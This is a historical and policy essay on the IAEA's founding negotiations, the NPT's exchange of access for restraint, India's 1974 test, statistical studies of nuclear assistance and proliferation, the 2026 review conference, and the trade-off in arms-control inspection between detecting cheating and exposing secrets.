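Countries that wanted reactors were promised fuel, training and equipment, and gave up very little by joining. A member's only automatic obligation was to pay its share of the agency's costs. Members did not have to accept inspection, buy through the agency or put conditions on their own exports. Röhrlich observes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments adopted the controls they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones. The lack of obligations is a large part of why 81 states could approve the same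 text.

### India's objection to safeguards

The first draft had dealt with inspection only in general terms. Before the group of twelve met, American officials worked out the minimum inspection provisions they thought necessary for the United States to supply the agency with fissile material. They modelled these provisions on the agreements the United States was already signing with individual countries, and they became Article XII of the Statute.

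Under Article XII, the agency can examine the design of a plant, require records and reports, and approve the method of reprocessing used fuel. It can send inspectors, who have access at all times to the places, data and people concerned. If the Board finds that a country has broken its agreement, the Board must report this to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

These powers were strong, but they applied only to projects that the agency assisted and to arrangements that governments asked it to inspect. A country that mined its own uranium could run a reactor without inspection, while a country that got uranium for an identical reactor through the agency had to accept inspection of the fuel, of the plutonium that the fuel produced, and of any further plutonium made with that. Bhabha, speaking for India, argued that a country that began its nuclear programme with the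 agency's help would never be free of safeguards. India particularly opposed applying them to natural uranium, because this would favour countries with their own reserves.

The Indian delegation also objected to a clause that let the agency demand custody of surplus plutonium. Bhabha said the clause would allow "23 gentlemen in Vienna" to dominate the countries they assisted. Several other developing countries compared the system to colonialism. The University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* describes their fear of a world divided into atomic "haves" and "have-nots".

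India was right that the burden of inspection would fall on countries without bombs. Bechhoefer and Stein expected that the countries already making fissile material, which then included the three with bombs (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain), would probably never ask the agency for help and so would escape inspection. But equal treatment would have required inspectors in American and Soviet plants, and the 1946 plan had already failed over that demand. The practical alternative to unequal safeguards was to spread the technology with no safeguards. India also had its own reasons for wanting weaker rules. It planned to run its CIRUS reactor on natural uranium, and that reactor later produced the plutonium for an Indian nuclear explosion.

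The Soviet Union gave India some support, as did France, which resented American attempts to stop it from getting the bomb. Britain and Canada backed the United States, and most of Article XII survived. India won a phrase limiting the agency's powers to what was "relevant to the project or arrangement". The French and Swiss delegations found a compromise on plutonium that let a country keep what it needed for research and for its own reactors, and reclaim any surplus from the agency when needed for similar uses.

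Even this limited system looked hard to run. One American task force estimated that a medium-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors.

### Seats on the Board

Negotiators also argued about who would apply safeguards. The Statute gives most decisions to a Board of Governors rather than to the annual General Conference of all members. The Board approves safeguards agreements, appoints inspectors and judges whether a country has cheated.

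The eight original drafters first considered giving each country votes in proportion to its contributions, but experts told them there was no reliable way to value the contributions. They then considered naming permanent members, but all eight wanted to be named. Their 1955 draft proposed a Board of 16.

India proposed the formula that settled the matter. It divided the world into eight regions and filled the seats like this:

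| Seats | Who would hold them |
|---|---|
| 5 | The most advanced nuclear countries anywhere: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada |
| 5 | The most advanced country in each region without one of those five: Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan and Australia |
| 2 | Uranium producers, alternating between Belgium and Portugal and between Czechoslovakia and Poland |
| 1 | A supplier of technical assistance, expected to be a Scandinavian country |
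| 10 | Members elected by the General Conference for two years |

The Statute describes these categories without naming the countries, so a country that advanced could gain a seat without an amendment. The formula also benefited the twelve governments that drafted it. Nine of them, including India, could expect to sit on the Board continuously, and the other three would serve every second year.

Apart from Japan, Poland and the Scandinavian countries, states outside the group got only the elected seats and modest additions to the powers of the General Conference. An amendment by Indonesia and Pakistan, passed by 76 votes to none with four abstentions, let the Conference discuss and make recommendations on anything within the scope of the Statute. The budget also needed the Conference's approval, but if the Conference disliked the figures, it could only send them back to the Board.

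### Stalin's death and Eisenhower's commitment

Both superpowers changed leaders in the first months of 1953, a factor that the claim about three conditions leaves out. Fischer considers it inconceivable that the Soviet Union would have agreed to create the IAEA in Stalin's last years. Stalin had refused to let Soviet scientists mix freely with foreigners and had kept the country out of organisations such as UNESCO, which it joined in 1954.

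Stalin's death alone did not bring the Soviet Union into the talks. He died on 5 March 1953, and his successors rejected the American proposal for more than a year before joining them in July 1955, 28 months after his death. Molotov, who delivered the refusal, had been Stalin's foreign minister.

Stalin's death probably made agreement a good deal more likely, but whether it was necessary is less certain than Fischer suggests. Stalin's main objection in 1946 was to foreign inspectors on Soviet territory, and the IAEA sent none there. In June 1947, with Stalin firmly in power, the Soviet Union proposed reports and inspections for national nuclear programmes, including those of both superpowers. The United States and its allies thought the proposed controls inadequate. The Soviet offer may have been propaganda, but Eisenhower's was partly propaganda too. Because the agency's terms were modest,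 even Stalin might have accepted the agency once it was going ahead without him.

Eisenhower's contribution is easier to trace. He chose the idea and announced it himself to the General Assembly. When Hall considered whether the United States should withdraw, one drawback he saw was a serious loss of face for the President. A leader's public commitment thus helped keep the project going when officials had good reasons to doubt it. Truman had made a similar commitment in 1945, but he then left the negotiations to Baruch.

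Eisenhower did not have to take much political risk to create the agency that emerged. The offer was popular, and it took no weapons away from the armed forces. Making the agency the main channel for American nuclear exports would have been riskier, because many members of Congress did not trust an organisation that included the Soviet Union. He did not win that argument. There is even less sign that Soviet leaders took a political risk for the agency, since joining required so little of them.

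### What became of the plan

The bank of fissile material remained small. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and offered to match what others gave before July 1960. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kilograms and Britain 20. Counting one weapon per "significant quantity" of 25 kilograms, the American pledge was enough for 200 weapons, while the American stockpile grew by more than 17,000 between 1953 and 1960. Within a decade, highly enriched uranium was too plentiful for a bank to restrain the arms race.

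Most nuclear sharing bypassed the agency. By the end of 1959 the United States had signed cooperation agreements with 42 countries, and by 1968 the Soviet Union had signed them with 26. Congress preferred direct agreements because it could choose the recipients and apply American safeguards, and buyers usually found it simpler to deal with the manufacturer. Time magazine had described the original idea as a way to spare recipients political commitments and donors suspicion. A few governments did use the agency for this purpose. Mexico and Yugoslavia ordered power reactors through it to distance themselves from the real supplier, but the agency's part in the sale was a formality.

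This left the agency's inspectors with little to inspect at first. The safeguards in the Statute covered individual plants and supplies of fuel, so a country could accept them on one reactor and run another without them. The agency's early programme was mostly training, safety standards and the use of radioactive materials in medicine and farming. Its budget for 1958 was about $3.5 million, with a target of $250,000 in voluntary contributions for fellowships. Fischer writes in *Looking back* that when the agency opened, it had no early prospect of carrying out any of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind for it in 1953.

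The small first step therefore did not lead to the disarmament Eisenhower had hoped for. Governments had reached agreement by leaving out the hardest questions, which were no easier to answer in 1957 than in 1953. But the agreement left them with a working organisation whose duties they could expand.

At the New York conference on the agency's Statute, Thailand proposed, apparently at American prompting, that any state should be able to ask the agency to inspect its own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they could not imagine a government imposing safeguards on itself. They accepted the clause, but a drafting committee working late at night did not bother to add a way to recover the cost of these inspections. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections under the NPT.

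## Trading access for restraint, and whether sharing spread the bomb

By the mid-1960s a country could buy a reactor and accept inspection of that reactor alone, or look for a supplier that required no inspection. Under the NPT, most countries would promise not to acquire the bomb and open all their civilian nuclear work to inspectors, in return for access to peaceful technology and a promise of talks on disarmament. Scholars disagree about whether this exchange kept the number of nuclear-armed states low, and about whether the technology that suppliers shared helped some countries build the bomb.

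### The exchange, article by article

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in the text kept by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet that definition. Any other country counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built bombs since.

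| Article | Parties covered | Obligation | Deadline or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states | Give nobody nuclear weapons or control over them, and help no other state to make them | None |
| II | All other parties | Do not receive, make or seek help in making nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives | Safeguards under Article III |
| III | All other parties, and all exporters | Accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use; export to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards | Safeguards agreement in force within 18 months of the start of talks |
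| IV | All parties | Respect each other's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and cooperate in developing it | None |
| VI | All parties | Negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | None |

Article III of the NPT went much further than the IAEA's Statute, which left governments to choose what they submitted to inspection. A non-nuclear-weapon state that joined had to submit everything in its peaceful programme, including uranium it had mined and reactors it had built itself. The treaty did not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept any safeguards, though all five later volunteered some of their civilian plants for inspection.

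The rule for exporters applies even when the buyer is outside the treaty, but it covers only exported nuclear material and material that passes through exported equipment. A country outside the treaty could therefore buy an inspected reactor and run an uninspected one next to it.

Article IV calls the peaceful use of nuclear energy an "inalienable right" for parties that comply with Articles I and II. Because it lists no forbidden technologies, governments have claimed a right to enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can let a country get close to a bomb without breaking the treaty. Suppliers have to "facilitate" the fullest possible exchange, but the article does not require any supplier to sell a particular item to a particular buyer.

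Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without the bomb had to act first, as the Soviet Union would have done under the Baruch Plan. Most could accept this because they had no plans to build nuclear weapons. A party could also withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The treaty originally ran for only 25 years, so the nuclear-weapon states would eventually have to ask the others to renew it. In May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, and the countries without the bomb lost that source of pressure.

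### Why Washington and Moscow wanted it

In the 1950s each superpower helped some of its allies towards nuclear weapons. According to *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), the Soviet Union supplied China with parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants between 1958 and 1960, partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. The United States stationed nuclear weapons in allied European countries and shared some nuclear knowledge with them. It later proposed a "multilateral force" of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries.

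Both governments had turned against this kind of sharing by the mid-1960s. Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) attributes the change to the governments' experience with allies that got the bomb. France tested one in 1960 and became a more difficult member of NATO, and China tested one in 1964 after quarrelling with Moscow.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti is not convinced, and argues in a review collected by Maddux (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, that the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany and that both superpowers were responding to their new ability to destroy each other. While the United States was out of reach, putting missiles in allied countries had carried little risk for it. Once Soviet missiles could hit American cities, every additional government that controlled nuclear weapons added another way for a fatal war to start. Nuti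 cites a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. This is good evidence about Soviet motives, and suggests that Moscow cared little about proliferation in general.

The United States and the Soviet Union first had to agree on the wording of Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It forbids nuclear-weapon states to hand over nuclear weapons or control of them, which ruled out allied ownership of the bomb but let the United States keep its own bombs in Europe under American custody. In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. The drafts had no article on disarmament talks, so Mexico and other countries without nuclear weapons pressed for one, and for stronger wording on access to nuclear technology.

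### Bargain, collusion and guarantees

The drafting history supports the view of the treaty as a grand bargain, in which countries without the bomb gave up something valuable and received benefits in return. The superpowers would hardly have added Article VI if they had not needed other governments to sign. But the benefits look small compared with a nuclear deterrent. Dozens of countries already had agreements with American or Soviet suppliers by 1968, and Article VI did not remove any warheads.

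Others describe the treaty as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, similarly interprets Cold War arms control as part of a strategy for containing challenges to joint US and Soviet dominance. The size of the treaty's membership counts against this view, because two governments could not have coerced more than a hundred others into joining.

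Coe and Vaynman combine the two accounts in a game-theoretic model. They argue that most countries prefer a world with few nuclear powers and will forgo the bomb if their neighbours do. A few want it regardless, and the superpowers have to stop them by force or pressure, which is feasible only because so few countries need stopping.

Suppose the superpowers can coerce at most four countries. If three are determined to get the bomb, the superpowers can stop all three, and no other country gains a new nuclear neighbour. If ten are determined, at least six succeed. Their neighbours then reconsider whether to seek the bomb themselves, and the superpowers face even more countries that want it.

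Coercion also works only if neither superpower helps the other's target resist. If Washington cut off aid to a client over its weapons programme and Moscow replaced the aid, Washington would lose the client without stopping the programme. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the superpowers reached it privately, sometimes disguised it, and cooperated at the expense of particular countries. They found support for their model in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the treaty, and infer that the treaty system substantially reduced proliferation.

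The model explains persuasively why voluntary restraint and coercion depend on each other, but it makes the superpowers look more consistent than they were. The United States failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, and settled for asking them to keep quiet about their bombs. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Washington needed Pakistan's help, and President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said of the American objections to Pakistan's programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". Nuti finds the same pattern on the Soviet side and concludes that both superpowers enforced non-proliferation when nothing more urgent was at stake.

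Alliances provided another reason for restraint. Asterisk describes a trade in which the United States protected allies that gave up nuclear ambitions, while the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions among its own. This was a better offer than anything in the NPT because it gave governments that feared invasion a substitute for the bomb. Bell (2023) emphasises American power, including Washington's penalties for states that pursued nuclear weapons and its leverage over their civilian nuclear programmes. The United States combined guarantees with coercion in South Korea, which tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the mid-1970s. South Korea gave up the plant after the United States made clear that the purchase would endanger both the alliance and American support for its nuclear power stations.

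### India's reactor and the test of 1974

In 1955 Canada offered India a research reactor as development aid, and the two governments signed an agreement the following year. The reactor, CIRUS, was built at Trombay, near Bombay, and started up in 1960. It produced no electricity. It ran on natural uranium, which can sustain a chain reaction without enrichment if heavy water is used to slow the neutrons, because the heavier form of hydrogen in heavy water absorbs far fewer neutrons than ordinary hydrogen does. The United States supplied 21 tons of heavy water for the reactor.

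A reactor like CIRUS is a good source of plutonium, and an operator who removes the fuel early gets plutonium well suited to weapons. CIRUS could make somewhat under 10 kilograms in a good year, about one significant quantity.

Neither supplier had inspectors at the reactor, because the agreements predated the IAEA. India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and made the United States a similar promise about the heavy water. India also made much of the fuel, which weakened Canada's claim to the reactor's products. In the mid-1960s India began to extract plutonium from the used fuel at its own plant, using chemistry that had been public since the 1955 Geneva conference.

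China's nuclear test in 1964 gave India a strong motive for a weapons programme, since the two countries had fought a border war two years earlier. India refused to sign the NPT, which would have permanently classed it as a non-nuclear-weapon state and China as a nuclear one. In 1971 Canada warned India that it would regard any nuclear explosion as a breach of their agreement, but India did not accept this interpretation.

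On 18 May 1974, India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The phrase sounded less absurd then than it does now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both tried using nuclear explosions for excavation, and Article V of the NPT promised other members a share in any benefits. Article II still bans all nuclear explosives, because a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city. But India had not joined the treaty, so the only promises it broke were those to its suppliers, which had never defined "peaceful".

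Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation with India within days of the test and ended it in 1976. The Soviet Union did not criticise the test. According to Nuti, who draws on research by Balazs Szalontai, the Soviet Union no longer needed to make an example of India as a warning to West Germany, and it saw India as being of some use as a counterweight to China.

Without the Canadian reactor, CIRUS, India would almost certainly have tested a bomb later than it did. It had uranium and able physicists, but CIRUS was its only substantial source of plutonium free of inspection. It is much more doubtful that India would have gone without the bomb for good, because it feared China and was determined not to depend on foreign suppliers.

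### The suppliers tighten their terms

Suppliers had begun to coordinate before the Indian test. Article III of the NPT required safeguards on exported equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use but did not specify the equipment. A committee of NPT members started work on a list in 1971 and published it in 1974. It became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards.

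The committee could not bind France, a major exporter that was outside the treaty. After the Indian test, suppliers including France, the United States and the Soviet Union began to meet privately in London. This "London Club" became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 it published guidelines calling for members to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Buyers had to promise not to use their purchases for any nuclear explosive, which removed the ambiguity that India had used.

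The guidelines still allowed sales to a country that kept some of its plants closed to inspectors. In 1978 the United States passed a law against most such exports, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a similar rule in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. A buyer without the bomb then had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, whether or not it had joined the NPT. In 2008, at American request, the group exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. India could then buy foreign reactors while keeping its weapons.

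These controls weakened the promise of access. Article IV refers to the fullest possible exchange, but suppliers now decided among themselves which technologies to exchange. Developing countries complained that the terms had changed after they had signed. Their complaint had some merit, but their neighbours' restraint would have been much less valuable to them if suppliers had sold reprocessing plants without restriction. The shared rules also limited the kind of competition among suppliers that Gheorghe regards as a cause of proliferation.

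### What the statistical studies found

Several scholars have looked for a general pattern beyond India, and their results depend heavily on what they count as help.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann used the broadest measure, agreements between governments on civilian nuclear cooperation. He found that this cooperation made countries more likely to pursue and to acquire nuclear weapons, even when it consisted only of training scientists or providing research or power reactors. He concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof." For a companion study, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), he assembled data on more than 2,000 such agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found very little sign that concern about proliferation explained who received help.

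Kroenig examined a much narrower category, sensitive nuclear assistance, which he defines, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, as state-sponsored transfers of weapon designs, weapons-grade material or facilities for making that material. He combined case studies with a statistical analysis of all countries from 1945 to 2000, controlling for industrial capacity and other factors that affect whether a country wants a bomb or can build one. Countries that received sensitive assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, and so were countries above a certain level of industrial development.

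Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in that period, and three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. Israel had only a small research reactor in 1958. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend French tests. Israel had a bomb by 1967. China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design in the 1980s. Between 1987 and 2002, Pakistan supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea with the help of the scientist A. Q. Khan. Four of these six recipients now have the bomb.

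India is not among Kroenig's three, even though its plutonium came from a Canadian reactor. Counting it would raise the figure from three in nine to four in nine, so the result is sensitive to how a single case is classified.

*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, studies the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which gives members training, equipment and advice. Miller's summary of this literature in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) reports that countries that received the agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue or acquire the bomb. The fuel cycle includes mining, enrichment and reprocessing, so the finding does not apply to the agency's work on cancer treatment or crops.

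An increase in likelihood can sound larger than it is when the event is rare. Suppose a country without foreign help has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, and help doubles this to 1 per cent. Over thirty years, the chance of starting one rises from about 14 per cent to about 26 per cent. That is a serious increase, but about three in four countries that received help would still not have started a programme in that time.

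### Did the help cause the bombs?

Governments that want nuclear weapons have a reason to ask for nuclear technology, so countries that receive help could build bombs more often even if the help made no difference. Suppose there are 100 countries, of which 20 want the bomb. All 20 seek and receive civilian assistance, as do 40 of the other 80. Five of the 20 eventually build a bomb, and would have done so without help. About 8 per cent of the 60 countries with assistance then have the bomb, compared with none of the 40 without it.

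Suppliers' choices make it harder to tell whether sharing spread the bomb. In earlier work, Kroenig found that states are more likely to give sensitive assistance to countries that share an enemy with them. A country with a powerful enemy already has more reason to want a bomb. Controlling for military threats helps, but no data set measures how much a government wanted the bomb before anyone offered it a reactor.

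A better comparison is between countries that wanted the bomb and got help and countries that wanted it but got no help. Kroenig points to Egypt, which from the 1960s asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive assistance. Both refused, and Egypt never built a bomb. Iraq spent billions of dollars and failed with several methods of enrichment before settling on one. These cases make it hard to believe that French help made no difference to Israel. But Egypt may also have wanted the bomb less than Israel did, and six of Kroenig's nine countries succeeded without sensitive assistance.

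Miller, who also co-wrote the study of rival blocs discussed earlier, challenges the idea that civilian nuclear power leads to bombs. He compared countries that were generating nuclear electricity, or building reactors to do so, with countries that were not. Those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Among the countries that pursued them, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed.

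Miller accepts that power reactors make a bomb technically easier to build but thinks political effects offset this. An energy programme gives foreign intelligence agencies visible sites and known scientists to watch, draws their attention, and usually brings safeguards. It also makes sanctions more painful, because a country that gets part of its electricity from imported reactors and fuel has more to lose. Miller attributes much of this to governments that expected nuclear power to spread the bomb and acted to prevent it.

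Miller's result is reassuring but weaker than his title suggests. If 4 of 50 countries with energy programmes acquired the bomb, compared with 2 of 50 without them, the rate would be twice as high, but no standard test could distinguish the difference from chance. His measure also leaves out the reactors that have mattered most, CIRUS and Dimona, because they generated no electricity. His findings are therefore of little use for judging the risk from research reactors, which Fuhrmann's broader measure includes.

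There is strong evidence that sensitive assistance helped countries get the bomb sooner, and it may have decided whether some of them got it at all. The evidence that ordinary civilian cooperation spread the bomb is much weaker. The clearest failure of civilian cooperation is India, where the suppliers relied on a promise and had no inspectors.

### The forecasts of many more nuclear states

Kennedy's warning in 1963 of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries matched expert opinion. Asterisk cites a survey of forecasts from 1949 to 1964, the overwhelming majority of which treated further spread as inevitable. A month before Kennedy spoke, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel did. India and South Africa followed within the decade, and the other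 four never built one.

By the end of the 1970s, seven or eight states had nuclear weapons, depending on whether South Africa's first device counts, so Kennedy's range was too high by at least seven. How much of that gap was due to trading access for restraint?

Part of the gap probably arose because forecasters counted the countries that could build a bomb and assumed that most would. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country with the physical ability to build a bomb had yet resisted the temptation. Only four countries had tested one by then, too few to support a general rule. Many governments decided that the drawbacks of a bomb outweighed its benefits.

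American military guarantees may also help explain restraint. Of the four countries McNamara wrongly predicted would build nuclear weapons, Australia, Japan and West Germany had such guarantees. But Sweden abstained without one, and Britain and France built bombs despite having the same protection, so a guarantee was neither necessary nor sufficient. All four of the countries that abstained had access to civilian nuclear technology well before they joined the NPT. India had access too and still built a bomb, so access alone cannot explain who abstained.

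The threat of losing access explains more of the restraint. South Korea had nuclear power stations to protect when the United States objected to its reprocessing plant, and a country without any would have been harder to pressure. But American protection was also at stake, so access was only part of the reason for South Korea's restraint. Sharing probably kept a few countries from getting nuclear weapons, mostly by giving suppliers something to withhold. But deliberate help with sensitive technology sped up the weapons programs of at least three countries, and probably more, and civilian help sped up India's. The net effect of all nuclear sharing on the spread of weapons could be close to zero. The case for sharing under full safeguards is stronger, because the transfers that did the most damage took place without them.

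### The treaty in 2026

Nine countries have nuclear weapons in 2026. Five are the treaty's nuclear-weapon states. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), a count that still includes North Korea.

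The parties meet every five years to review how the treaty is working. The latest review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) identifies the conflict over Iran as the main cause. The IAEA's Board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the United States and Israel had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that were under safeguards. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks.

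The disarmament half of the exchange did badly too. The five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft, including language on the urgency of disarmament and on a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which had expired. They also removed the principle that extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely does not entitle them to keep their weapons indefinitely. Countries without the bomb had less to bargain with than they had before 1995.

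A failed conference does not change anyone's legal obligations, and the treaty survived earlier failures in 1980, 1990 and 2005. The loss of great-power cooperation is more worrying because, as Coe and Vaynman argue, the system depends on it. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that competition among the United States, China and Russia is eroding this cooperation. The conference offered some support for that view. The five nuclear-weapon states could still cooperate to protect their own arsenals, but a paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme disappeared from the final draft, apparently because Russia objected.

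## Whether cheating can be detected without exposing secrets

A government that admits foreign inspectors can't be sure its rivals will use what they learn only to look for cheating. An inspector who checks a missile factory for banned missiles also sees the permitted ones, the guards and the layout of the building. Inspectors need enough access to tell whether the agreement is working, but not so much that the inspected country becomes easier to attack. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 simplified the inspectors' task by banning national uranium mines and enrichment plants, but it still required foreigners on Soviet territory, which Stalin would not allow.

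### A model of the dilemma

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this dilemma is the main obstacle to arms control. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and two rivals could keep the same balance of power for less money if they cut back in step. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because it doesn't explain why a country would refuse to prove its compliance by letting inspectors go everywhere.

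In their model, one country is tempted to arm and another monitors it. Suppose a secret weapon would be worth 100 to the first country. An attempt to build one costs 2 and has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding before the next inspection, so the expected gain is 18. If the attempt comes to light, the country loses the benefits of the agreement, worth 40. A successful attempt always comes to light, because the country will want to use the weapon as a threat. A failed one comes to light only if inspectors notice it, with probability d. The expected loss is therefore 8 + 32d, and the country no longer gains from cheating once d reaches about 31 per cent.

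The monitoring country must also prefer keeping the agreement to exploiting what its inspectors have learned. Suppose the agreement is worth 50 to it and attacking is worth 30 + 40d, where d is the level of inspection, because more thorough inspection reveals more weak points. It will keep the agreement as long as d is no more than 50 per cent, so any level between 31 and 50 per cent satisfies both sides. If inspections reveal twice as much, attacking is worth 30 + 80d and the maximum falls to 25 per cent. No level of inspection then satisfies both sides, because the maximum is below the 31 per cent minimum.

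The model implies that if inspections revealed cheating and nothing else, two countries could always reach an agreement, however hostile they were and however tempting the weapon. By contrast, Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while its rivals want to upset it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, adds that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. This second objection is more serious for the model, which assumes that a country caught cheating will face consequences, because inspectors can't make a government respond to the violations they report.

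### Battleships, missiles and palaces

The naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited large warships without inspectors, and the limits held until the mid-1930s. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The same governments also discussed limits on armies and aircraft. France insisted on inspections because factories that made civilian aeroplanes could switch to bombers. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how small its stocks of war material were. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned this, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to help against a German attack. The talks on armies and aircraft ended without an agreement.

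The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of land-based missiles. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could miss, so both sides needed inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. It later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspection mostly to hide waste and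 incompetence.

Iraq is the most disputed of Coe and Vaynman's cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, it had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its attempt to build a nuclear one, and by 1996 it had suspended all three programmes. But it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to want access to that office, which had also hidden the weapons programmes, but Saddam also had good reason to refuse, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was encouraging coups against him. Senior American officials took his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

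Recordings of Saddam's private meetings support this account of his motives. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the war would have been avoided if inspections had posed no danger to him, which is harder to accept. The United States wanted to remove Saddam as well as his weapons, and no inspection could have removed him. Iraq had also concealed most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected, so the suspicion that it was still hiding weapons was reasonable, though wrong by 2003.

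The rivalries that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but we can't infer from it how much of the spending the dilemma caused, because most of those governments had other reasons to arm.

### Telling military from civilian use

Some technologies make the dilemma much worse than others. Political scientists have attributed the difference to two properties and tested this explanation on 24 kinds of armament, from early firearms to drones.

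"Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use of a technology. It depends on what the military and civilian versions look like, whether they need separate production lines, where their owners deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need more access to detect cheating.

"Integration" is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, the same access exposes more secrets. An inspector in a drone factory may learn about power systems that go into many other products, while one in an enrichment plant learns almost nothing about the country's tanks.

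Some of the 24 technologies changed over time, which makes 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft: agreements with no inspectors or with limited access |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology: agreements possible with intrusive inspection | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

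Long-range missiles became easier to monitor without exposing secrets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their numbers. Because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for satellites as for warheads, the United States asked for extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s military missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets were larger and took off from well-known sites above ground. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits in 1972.

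Better spy satellites, to which Coe and Vaynman attribute that agreement, don't fully explain it. American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962, but had trouble working out which rockets were for war. The change in the rockets therefore explains part of what better satellites do not. Satellites still mattered, because silos are only easy to count from above.

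Satellites became harder to control by treaty. In 1967 governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American officials thought they could recognise such a weapon from the ground. During the 1970s satellites spread through the armed forces and the economy, and spacecraft became able to dock with each other, which meant that a craft able to repair a satellite could also wreck it. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could disclose information that created "an unacceptable risk". Poor relations are a weaker explanation for the last failure, because the United States and the Soviet Union reached an agreement on missiles, the INF Treaty, in the same years.

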